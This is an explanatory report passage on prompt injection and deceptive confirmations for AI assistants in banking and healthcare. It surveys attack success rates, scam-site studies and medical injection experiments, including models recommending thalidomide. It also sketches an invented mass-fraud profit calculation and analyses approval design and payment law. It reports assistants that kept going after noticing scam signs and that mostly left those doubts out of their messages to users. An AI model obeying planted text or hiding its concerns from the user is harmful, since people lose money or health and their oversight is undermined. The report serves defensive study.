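Still, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Attackers don't choose their methods at random, so the real rate could be higher. Results also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded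 by the 200th attempt.

The number of attempts matters because most attackers can afford more than one. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20%. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict 99% for a hundred. Repeated attempts therefore raise the attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent, probably because nothing the attacker tries works in some scenarios.

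An attacker can also target many people at once. Suppose he sends one cent to each of 100,000 bank customers, which costs him €1,000. If 10% of them ask their assistant about recent transactions, and the assistant proposes his payment in 1% of those conversations, he gets 100 proposals. If half of these customers approve a payment of €50, he takes €2,500. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an attack can be profitable even when 99% of the assistants that read the text don't propose the payment.

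The calculation treats customers as independent, but they aren't. Customers of one bank probably all use the same model, so a text that works on one account is likely to work on many, while one that fails may fail everywhere. An attacker therefore benefits from testing the text on his own account first. But thousands of identical transfers are conspicuous, the sending bank knows who holds the account, and a bank can act quickly once someone reports the problem.

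On balance, better models have made attacks harder, but attackers still have reason to try. Protection also depends on the model. The weakest model in the table was about 20 times as likely to fail as the strongest, and few people who use an assistant in a banking app know which model it runs on.

### Fraud without an injected instruction

Tests of prompt injection mostly measure whether a model obeys planted commands. A scam website doesn't need planted commands, because it can offer something the user asked for on terms she wouldn't accept. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reports of real ones, including fake shops, rental listings and investment schemes. They gave assistants ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental. Every site showed a warning sign before the last step. On one rental site, it was a $150 deposit payable to a private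 person, with a notice that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

The assistants completed the final action in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, although it had the highest rate of successful injections in Anthropic's comparison. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model's resistance to injected commands seems to be a poor predictor of how it handles a dishonest seller.

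Many of the assistants noticed something was wrong. After raising a concern, they still proceeded in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), but in only 3 of 360 episodes that involved passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet (under 1%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for the model, the language and the position of the warning sign, and they don't claim to know its cause. One plausible explanation is that a payment is often part of the task, so an odd payment looks like a variation on what the user wanted, whereas a request for a password looks like something new.

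The assistants' own explanations fit this. In 317 of the 354 deceived episodes where an assistant expressed concern, it cited the user's request as the reason to continue. Some assistants treated a spending limit as consent to unexpected fees. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was fraudulent, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. When the researchers added one sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points in the three models they tested this way, and the completion rate on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

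These rates do not predict what would happen in ordinary browsing. The researchers added the warning sign on about half the sites, based on how that type of fraud usually works, and they chose the starting site for every task. The assistants also acted without a user's approval. In a product that requires approval, they would have proposed the same mistaken actions instead of taking them.

The user might not have learned of the assistant's doubts from such a proposal. Wu and colleagues looked at 220 episodes in which the assistant was deceived, noted a specific concern near the end, and wrote a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the assistant's intermediate notes but in none of its messages.

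## Planted requests in health records

A planted request is the health counterpart of a planted transaction. The same three conditions apply, but the patient or a clinician approves something like a prescription renewal or the release of a record. No publicly documented case appears to exist, but this is only weak evidence of safety, because few assistants could have made such a request. Since the consumer health connections are read-only, a patient's assistant would need another way to act, such as a browser logged in to a patient portal. Assistants that prepare renewals and orders are newer, and most work under a clinician's review.

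### What an outsider could gain

| Action | Who could gain | Who approves | Who else checks | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Someone who diverts the drugs, or a seller who profits from each order | The patient, and usually a prescriber | A pharmacist, sometimes an insurer | Yes, until the patient takes the drug |
| Changing the pharmacy or delivery address | A thief who collects the package, or a pharmacy seeking customers | The patient | Often nobody | Yes for later deliveries, rarely for a package already sent |
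| Sharing a record | A blackmailer, a data broker or an abusive relative | The patient | Often nobody | No |
| Booking an appointment | A clinic that charges for visits | The patient | The clinic's reception | Usually, perhaps for a fee |
| Filing an insurance claim | A provider billing for care it never gave | The patient or the clinic | The insurer | Usually, but corrections take time |
| Signing an order that an assistant drafted | A supplier of the drug or test, or someone who wants to hurt the patient | The clinician | A pharmacist, nurse or laboratory | Only before someone carries it out |

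The professional checks cluster around drugs and tests. An address change or a disclosure often has only the patient's approval to stop it.

### A renewal with a new address

Suppose a man takes a blood pressure tablet and receives 90 days' supply by post. He asks his assistant to renew it. The assistant searches his email for the last order and also finds a fake pharmacy notice, sent by a thief, that gives a new delivery address for him. The assistant puts this address on the renewal. The confirmation shows the correct name, drug, dose, quantity and price, with the thief's address at the bottom. The man has renewed this prescription a dozen times, so he approves it.

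The prescriber and the pharmacist may then review the request. The prescriber considers whether the patient should still take this drug at this dose, and the pharmacist considers whether it is safe with his other medicines. Both are right to approve the request, but neither knows whether he has moved.

If each of them works independently and notices the altered detail with probability c, the request gets through with probability

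(1 − c_patient) × (1 − c_prescriber) × (1 − c_pharmacist).

Extra reviewers only help if they check the detail the attacker changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient would notice any altered detail 20% of the time, and each of two professionals would notice a tenfold dose 70% of the time. A tenfold dose then gets through in 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7%, of cases. If neither professional checks addresses, an altered address gets through in 80% of cases.

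A real thief would probably prefer a more expensive drug than blood pressure tablets, but the patient's loss doesn't depend on the drug's resale value. He may learn of the theft only when his tablets run out, and his insurer may refuse to pay for a second supply so soon after the first.

### How health differs from money

Unlike a payment, which a bank can refund, the disclosure of a diagnosis can't be undone. Withdrawing an assistant's permission stops it from reading more of a record but doesn't affect copies already sent. One disclosure can also affect many people if the assistant works for a hospital. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks for health systems, gives the example of a poorly secured model that releases a list of every patient with HIV.

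Harm may also take longer to notice. A missing £480 appears on the next bank statement, but the effects of missing a drug or taking an unnecessary one can look like ordinary illness. If the man's blood pressure rises, he and his doctor may blame the disease and not look for an attacker. This is another reason not to infer much from the lack of known cases.

### Experiments on medical advice

Most experiments on prompt injection in medicine measure wrong advice, meaning a false diagnosis or an unsafe recommendation. A wrong action changes an order, a delivery or who holds a record. Wrong advice can hurt a patient who follows it, but a patient who is told to take a prescription drug still has to get it from someone, while an order waiting for a signature may need only a click to approve.

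*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented experiment of this kind. It tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on 12 scenarios in which a patient asks for help. Each model went through each scenario three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. Partway through the attacked dialogues, software added manipulative text to the patient's message to promote an unsafe recommendation, in some cases citing invented research or treatment guidelines. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Two turns later, the recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the attacked dialogues.

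The recommendations varied a lot in severity. All 45 attacks involving red ginseng, a herbal remedy, succeeded, but some would mainly delay proper treatment. At the other extreme, attacks tried to get the models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times, while the other two models recommended it every time.

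In October 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario with larger models and a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the dangerous recommendation in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave it in four of five. Fifteen runs of one scenario are too few for a precise rate, but they show that larger models were vulnerable too.

These results are a poor guide to planted requests, though, because the attacker could alter the patient's own message, for example through malicious code in her browser, which an outsider normally can't do. Models tend to give more weight to a user's words than to documents, so the same text in a referral letter might have worked less often. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, tests the two routes separately, with the attack either in the user's question or in reference material that contradicts medical guidelines.

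Some experimental medical systems have several models discuss a case. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that they all read the same record, so text planted there reaches every one of them. If an attacker corrupted only one model, the others would still have clean information and could disagree with it. The paper proposes a defence that checks whether the clinical judgements in the record fit the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results. This could expose a false diagnosis but not a false delivery address, which can't be checked against those findings.

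### Experiments on medical actions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, come closer to planted requests. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services in 14 areas of work, including medicine and finance, and planted text that tried to divert an assistant from a legitimate task. A program then checked whether the attacker had fully achieved his goal. They tested eight combinations of a model and the software framework that runs it:

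| Framework and model | Medical attacks that succeeded | Finance attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 15.5% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 49.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 7.1% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-OSS-120B | 62.1% | 33.6% |
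| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.9% | 54.8% |

Medical attacks succeeded more often than financial ones in seven of the eight combinations. The simple average of the success rates was 48% for medicine and 34% for finance, and the gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants often ignore planted text around payments because payments are sensitive. If that is right, the models haven't learned to be equally careful with medical tasks.

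The medical tasks may also have been easier to attack, since some attacks only had to produce wrong advice. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, describes two tasks from the same platform. In one, planted text led a model called Meta-SecAlign to diagnose the wrong bowel condition, and in the other, to order an unnecessary MRI scan with contrast dye. A model trained with the new method avoided both errors. Only the scan involved a wrong action, and a clinic that required a doctor's signature could have stopped it.

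The percentages are better for comparing assistants than for predicting attacks on patients. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had already worked on an assistant running GPT-5.1. They could also plant text in the descriptions of an assistant's tools. This tended to work better than planting it in the simulated services, but it takes more access than sending a message to a clinic. The models have also improved since then. GPT-5.5 had the lowest medical rate in the table, and OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

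### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic handle prescription renewals. According to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, the patient logs in, proves her identity and answers questions about her health. The system reviews her history, looks for reasons to stop the drug and, if it finds none, sends the renewal to her pharmacy. It may renew 192 drugs, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

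Soon after the launch, testers at the security company Mindgard fed Doctronic's public chatbot invented regulatory news, and it tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin to 30 milligrams every 12 hours, as reported in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The chatbot produced wrong text but took no wrong action, and the testers typed the false news themselves, so this was not an outsider's attack on a user. However, according to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the false dose ended up in a visit note of the kind that Doctronic forwards to a real doctor. The doctor would have seen the dose in a clinical summary, without the conversation that produced it.

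Doctronic replied that the renewal system in Utah works differently. Its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, says in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the system identifies drugs from the patient's medical records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, regardless of what the chatbot writes. Mindgard's founder said that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

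Pavelle is right that a manipulated model can't change the drug or the dose if ordinary software fixes both. But the claim that this software works as described comes mainly from the company and the state that run the pilot, and Mindgard, which sells security testing, had its own reason to publicise the flaws. There seems to be no public, independent attack test of the renewal system itself. The limits Pavelle describes also concern which drug a patient gets and how much, so they would not by themselves catch a false address at a mail-order pharmacy.

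About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in the first months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases it asked for more information, such as a laboratory test, and the doctors considered 31% of these requests too cautious. These disagreements suggest that the doctors weren't approving everything automatically. But they work for Doctronic, the number of cases was limited, and agreement about ordinary renewals doesn't measure how well they would spot a planted one.

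Later pilots plan to reduce this review. August AI, another company with an agreement in Utah, checks each renewal against data from Surescripts, a US prescription network, and cannot change a dose. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says prescribers will at first review August AI's renewals before they reach the patient, and in later phases only afterwards. Nolla Health's system can write new prescriptions, though only for eight acne creams and similar products. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the system sends them, and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards. After that, the physician checks at least 10% once a month.

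Reviewing a random 10% of prescriptions can reveal an attack on many patients but will usually miss an attack on one. If each prescription has a 10% chance of review, and the reviewer always recognises a planted one, the chance of finding at least one of n planted prescriptions is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10% for one prescription, 52% for seven and about 90% for 22. Patients may have used the medicine before the attack is found. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling.

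### Clinicians who approve by habit

Long before AI assistants existed, clinicians were overriding warnings from electronic prescribing systems about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

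Overriding a medication alert can be the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts and that about 53% of the overrides examined were appropriate. The doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But people who see many irrelevant warnings learn to dismiss warnings quickly, including the occasional important one. A clinician who signs dozens of correct drafts a day could similarly get used to approving them without reading carefully. The evidence on alerts doesn't prove this, since dismissing a warning differs from approving a draft, but it makes it unsafe to assume that clinicians read every draft carefully.

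Similar drug names cause a related problem. Hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, is easy to confuse in a list with hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure. Many hospitals and manufacturers therefore capitalise the parts that differ, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAZINE, a style known as tall man lettering. *Drug Name Confusion* (Filik, Purdy and colleagues, 2004) found that people in laboratory tests made fewer errors picking out a drug pack when the names were written this way. But *Tall Man Lettering and Potential Prescription Errors* (Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) found no measurable drop in potential mix-ups at 42 US children's hospitals after the style was introduced, based on nine years of data. Actual mix-ups are rare and hard to count, so a small benefit is still possible.

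A more basic limitation is that lettering, which helps a reader who knows which drug she wants but might misread the name, can't help a patient who has no idea that the address or the recipient in a planted request needs checking. In the medical task of Li and colleagues' experiment on agent-mediated deception, only 7.3% of participants noticed that something was wrong.

### Agents in clinical systems

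On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced computer-use agents for health organisations. The agents click and type in record systems and insurers' websites as an employee would, so they are useful where the software offers no direct connection. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. In one example, the agent reads a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafts ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver and a separate note for the chart. A clinician must approve the message before it is sent and the note before it is signed.

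This approval step is most reliable if the record system refuses to accept a signature from the agent. If only the model's instructions prevent it from signing, planted text that gets it to disregard them might also get it to sign. OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* lists controls outside the model: role-based access, single sign-on and audit logs. The logs could help investigators reconstruct a planted request, but only after someone suspects one.

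OpenAI tested Astra on complex tasks from a record system's inbox, and reviewers rated 99% of its actions clinically safe across 325 tasks. This result is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it does not measure resistance to attack. An inbox is a natural place for an attack because patients and outside offices can write to it.

A clinician who reviews the agent's drafts also needs the right information. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this with language models as the reviewers. She took correct runs of a clinical assistant in a simulated record system and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. Her main measure was

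Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run),

which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags both versions equally often. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error but still score 0.

When the judges saw only the task and the assistant's final answer, Δ was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they could also see the assistant's tool calls and the data the record system returned, Δ rose to 0.81 and false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the assistant's reasoning did not improve the judges' results overall, and it made them worse at noticing values that the assistant had misreported. Together, the judges and a rule-based program with access to the full record caught 97% of the errors.

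Ghafouri inserted mistakes rather than attacks, and her reviewers weren't people. But the result for unchanged answers follows from logic as much as from the experiment, because no reviewer can tell two cases apart if they look identical on the screen. A doctor who reads only the ibuprofen draft can tell whether it sounds sensible, but she has to open the weight records to check the dose for this child. If someone has planted a false weight in a document the clinic received, she would have to weigh the child again.

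## What an approval is supposed to establish

Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, has argued that a human should remain involved when money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. OpenAI relies on the same idea when it asks users to approve each Wallet purchase. If no payment goes through without the user's approval, an outsider who misleads the assistant should gain nothing. This reasoning depends on several assumptions, and a planted transaction can succeed if one of them is false.

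### The argument for approval

The full argument has five premises:

1. The assistant asks before every consequential action.
2. The confirmation states the action that will run.
3. The confirmation contains what the user needs to judge that action.
4. The user compares the action with what she intended, and refuses if they differ.
5. Only the user can answer.

If all five premises are true, no consequential action takes effect against the user's intentions. Suppose the assistant is about to pay a stranger. It has to ask the user first, and the payment goes through only if she herself says yes. Because the confirmation describes the payment correctly and in enough detail, she would see that it isn't the payment she wanted and refuse. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one premise.

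If the assistant doesn't ask, the user has nothing to inspect, so someone has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval. These aren't always obvious. A developer might let the assistant save a builder's new account number without asking, because saving it moves no money, but the next payment to the builder would go to that account.

If the confirmation doesn't match the action, reading it carefully doesn't make users any safer. A user who checks every line of a false description will only become more confident that the wrong payment is correct.

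If the confirmation looks the same whether the money goes to the builder or the stranger, she can't use it to tell whether the payment is right. The doctor who reads only the ibuprofen draft has the same problem. She can approve every payment and sometimes lose money, or refuse every payment and stop using the assistant to pay bills.

Having all the information doesn't help a user who doesn't compare it with what she intended. How often users skip this comparison is an empirical question. An approval also stops being evidence of what she wants if someone or something else can give it, such as a thief holding her unlocked phone or an assistant that can click the button itself.

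The argument is fragile because it needs all five premises to hold. As an invented example, suppose each premise holds independently in 90% of the cases in which an outsider has set the payee. All five then hold in 0.9^5, or 59%, of those cases. In the other 41%, the argument does not show that approval protects the user, although the user may still get lucky. A developer who makes one premise certain, say by building a perfect display, raises the share of cases in which all five hold only to 0.9^4, or 66%.

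### Four kinds of look-alike confirmation

A look-alike confirmation resembles the one the user expects but stands for a different action or altered details. A confirmation comes from some source and describes an action, which has details and consequences. Each of these gives a way for it to mislead. Suppose the woman with the builder's bill intends to pay £480 into the builder's account:

| Kind | What she sees | What her approval does | What goes wrong |
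|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | The builder's name, £480 and an account number | Sends £480 to that number, which belongs to a stranger | She doesn't know the right number, or doesn't compare |
| False description | "£480 to the builder's usual account" | Sends £480 to a different account | The confirmation doesn't match the action |
| Missing consequence | "Save the builder's new bank details" | Redirects this payment and all later ones | The confirmation lacks information she needs |
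| Imitated screen | A page that looks like her bank's payment screen | Allows a payment that the bank never showed her | The bank isn't the one asking |

The approval screen can accurately show every field of a payment order that contains a wrong detail. Careful reading helps if the user knows what the detail should be, as when one letter of a familiar company name has changed, but not if it is an account number she has never learned. In the prescription renewal, the wrong detail is the thief's delivery address, which the patient could catch because he knows where he lives.

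The description in a confirmation can be false even if the outsider never tampers with it. The model may write the sentence that the user reads separately from the fields of the tool call, so the two can disagree. For example, the assistant might describe the account as "usual" because the builder is familiar, but fill in the account number from the altered invoice.

It is hard to ensure that an approval screen leaves out nothing important, because every action has more consequences than a screen can list. The prompt "Share your records with this clinic" may be accurate but omit that the request covers ten years of psychiatric notes. A designer has to decide in advance which consequences matter enough to show.

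An imitated screen exploits the trust people place in a bank or a hospital, as the false login request in bunq's app did. It leads to a planted transaction only if the assistant's payment needs the user's approval to go through.

The kinds can overlap. In the original version of the example, the confirmation showed only the builder's name and £480, not the account number, which determines where a bank transfer goes. This is a false description if the name is supposed to identify who gets the money, and a missing detail if the name is only a label.

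### What you see is what you sign

Engineers faced the problem of false descriptions long before AI assistants existed. A digital signature is calculated from the bits of a file, and it proves that the holder of a secret key signed exactly those bits. People can't read bits, so a program has to display them as a readable document. If the program is faulty or malicious, the signer may see a contract for £480 while her signature covers one for £4,800.

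The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the page on the screen to match the content being signed. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, cites a 2008 paper by Jøsang and AlFayyadh for the principle and notes that attacks on how documents appear have repeatedly broken it.

Some banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account) apply the principle with a trusted display. A secure chip sends the transaction details directly to the device's screen, bypassing the ordinary software that an attacker might control. Even if her computer is infected, the owner can read the true amount and recipient before pressing the button. This protects her against false descriptions, and also against imitated screens if she knows which device to look at. But it would show the stranger's account number on the builder's bill accurately,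 without revealing that the account isn't the builder's.

### The European rule on payment codes

EU law contains a related requirement called dynamic linking. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that has to verify a customer for an online payment must use at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

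For online payments, the bank must also make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either must make it invalid. This is an example of binding, the guarantee that an approval is valid only for the exact action that the user saw. A simple design would compute

code = f(secret key, amount, payee),

and the bank would repeat the calculation with the payment order it received. If someone had changed €480 to €4,800 in the meantime, the two codes would differ and the bank would refuse. The European Commission left the technology open, so banks can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering throughout the process. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, from the UK's Financial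 Conduct Authority, contains the same rule on dynamic linking.

Dynamic linking stops changes made after the customer approves a payment. In the builder's case, the assistant enters the stranger's account number before the bank asks for approval. The woman therefore approves a payment to the stranger, her code is valid for it, and dynamic linking protects it from alteration.

A separate check that the payee's name matches the account number could help more. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 9, 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). If the payment order combines the builder's name with a stranger's account, the check should reveal the mismatch. It wouldn't catch the fraud if the altered invoice also gave the stranger's name and a plausible reason for paying him.

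The rule is weaker for batches. If the assistant pays all the month's bills at once, the wording requires the code to match the total and the specified payees, but not the amount for each payee. Suppose the batch contains €480 for a builder and €90 for a gas company. A code that covered only the €570 total and the two payees would still be valid if the amounts were swapped.

Banks can also skip the check altogether in some cases, so EU law doesn't guarantee that a customer has to approve every payment. They may do so for:

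- online payments of up to €30, as long as the total since the last check stays within €100 or there have been no more than five in a row;
- later payments in a series with the same amount and payee;
- transfers between the customer's own accounts at the same bank;
- payments that the bank's risk analysis rates as low-risk, within limits on amounts and fraud rates;
- payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted payees.

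The bank must verify the customer when she adds someone to the trusted list, but it doesn't have to verify her for each payment after that. If she approves adding the builder's false account details to the list, she could lose far more than if she approved a single payment of €480.

### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts these older ideas to AI coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer and often describe those commands in their own words when they ask for permission. Weng sees two differences from a hardware wallet. First, an attacker may control the component that writes the description. Second, the action may be a technical command whose effects are hard to determine, whereas a wallet transaction is easy to turn into readable details.

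The proposed solution is a mediator, a trusted program that stands between the agent and the computer. For each action A, the mediator computes a description R(A) from the action itself. A system has what Weng calls Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. **Truthful rendering.** The user sees R(A), which the mediator derives from A and not from the agent's account of it.
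2. **Faithfulness.** R(A) contains the facts about A that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys something permanently.
3. **Trusted path.** R(A) reaches the user, and her answer comes back, through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer.
4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run on the strength of the user's consent to R(A).

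No program can work out what every possible command does, so the faithfulness condition is an ideal. Weng therefore defines a weaker version, in which the mediator applies the label "uninspectable" or "high-risk" to any action it can't classify. The user may get an unhelpful warning, but never a reassuring description of an action the mediator couldn't classify.

Weng built a prototype of the parts that analyse actions, describe them and bind the approval to them. The prototype computes a fingerprint of the approved action and refuses to run anything with a different fingerprint. It refused all three substitutions in the test, which Weng presents as a check that the design works, not as an empirical result. Weng assumes that there is a trusted path and a way to stop an agent from bypassing the mediator, but the prototype includes neither.

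The analysis worked moderately well. Weng tested it on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. The prototype flagged 90% of them, 405 with a specific danger and 792 as uninspectable, and passed the other 10% as harmless. But on 28,798 examples of normal use, it also labelled 87% of commands uninspectable. Most of these warnings appeared only because a program wasn't on the mediator's list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce needless warnings but let more misuse through.

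These figures probably make the method look worse than it would be for payments. A payment order has a few standard fields, so a mediator could show the amount, account number, date and whether the payment repeats without interpreting a program. Someone would still have to write a list of facts that matter for payments, since Weng's list is about computers. A sensible list would include any change to saved bank details.

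Weng says the mechanism guarantees "fidelity of presentation, not comprehension" and leaves the study of what users understand to later work. In the case of the builder's bill, a mediator could show the woman £480 and the stranger's full account number on a screen that the assistant can't alter, and her approval could be valid only for that payment. All four conditions would hold, but the stranger would still get the money.

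She might understand every word on the screen and still be unable to tell whether the number is the builder's, because R(A) comes from A, and A doesn't show which number the builder really uses. Consent Integrity can rule out false descriptions and imitated screens, and it can make missing consequences less common, but someone still has to check the details against another source to catch a wrong one.

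### What an approval does in law

The user's approval may also decide who bears the loss. Payment law distinguishes authorised payments from unauthorised ones mainly by who initiated the payment and with what authority, and much less by whether the customer understood what she was approving.

| Rules | A thief pays with stolen login details | A fraudster deceives the customer into approving | An outsider deceives the assistant, and the customer approves |
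|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Unauthorised, with limits on the customer's liability | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered, but untested ground |
| UK reimbursement rules | Other UK rules apply | Covered in principle for scams involving bank transfers | Unclear |
| Current EU law | Refund by the end of the next business day | The customer mostly bears the loss | Probably the same |
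| Planned EU regulation | Refund, with some exceptions | Refund in certain cases, mainly if the fraudster posed as the bank | Unclear |

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank and prepaid accounts, while credit cards have separate rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* classes a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. According to Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, the question of the consumer's liability arises once the bank has investigated and confirmed that a transfer was unauthorised. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* then limits how much the consumer can lose, and allows any liability only if the bank gave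 the consumer certain information beforehand.

A customer who approves a payment in her own banking app has normally initiated it herself, so the payment seems to fall outside the definition even if someone lied to her. The CFPB's official comments make an exception for consumers forced to make a transfer at a cash machine, but not for those who make one because of a lie.

Under US rules, a customer who is tricked into giving a thief her password may be better protected than one who is tricked into approving the thief's payment. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if a third party tricked the consumer into sharing account details and then used them to make it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that the regulation's wording could support the opposite view, since the consumer did hand over access, but the official comment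 on fraud resolves the question in her favour. The National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* describes the statute similarly.

Matters are harder when an assistant signs in with the consumer's own login. The official comments say that if a consumer gives another person, such as a family member or co-worker, access and authority to make transfers, and that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person. An assistant that pays the wrong account looks a lot like a co-worker who does the same.

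But the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, without mentioning software. A bank could argue that the customer gave access to the company behind the assistant, which counts as a person, or that the assistant is only a tool she used to initiate the transfer herself. She loses under either argument. Her best reply is that the thief initiated the transfer, without authority, when he changed the account number. This fits the general definition better than it fits the comment on fraud, because the thief never obtained her login. Her approval of the payment also weakens the reply.

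Regulation E's wording doesn't resolve this dispute. Scripps News could not confirm that existing rules cover AI agents, so it gives a "mixed" rating to the claim that US consumers have strong legal protection when an agent makes an unauthorised transaction. IBTimes UK says that giving an agent access to an account is different from approving everything it then does, and that responsibility for a loss would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts.

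The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a judgment of October 15, 2026, about a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The thief used them to transfer about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

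The Court ruled that the bank had to refund an unauthorised payment at once, and by the end of the next business day at the latest. The bank can sue the customer afterwards if it can prove gross negligence. It may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer committed fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

This ruling helps customers whose login details a thief has used, but it doesn't make a payment unauthorised if the customer approved it. According to a commentary by Binar, existing EU rules leave the loss mainly with the payer when a fraudster persuades her to send the money. A European customer who approved the altered builder's invoice would probably bear most of the loss, whether or not an assistant had prepared the payment.

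The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would add some protection. The Paypers reported that a European Parliament committee had approved the text, that a final vote was provisionally set for December 14, 2026, and that the main refund rules would probably start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

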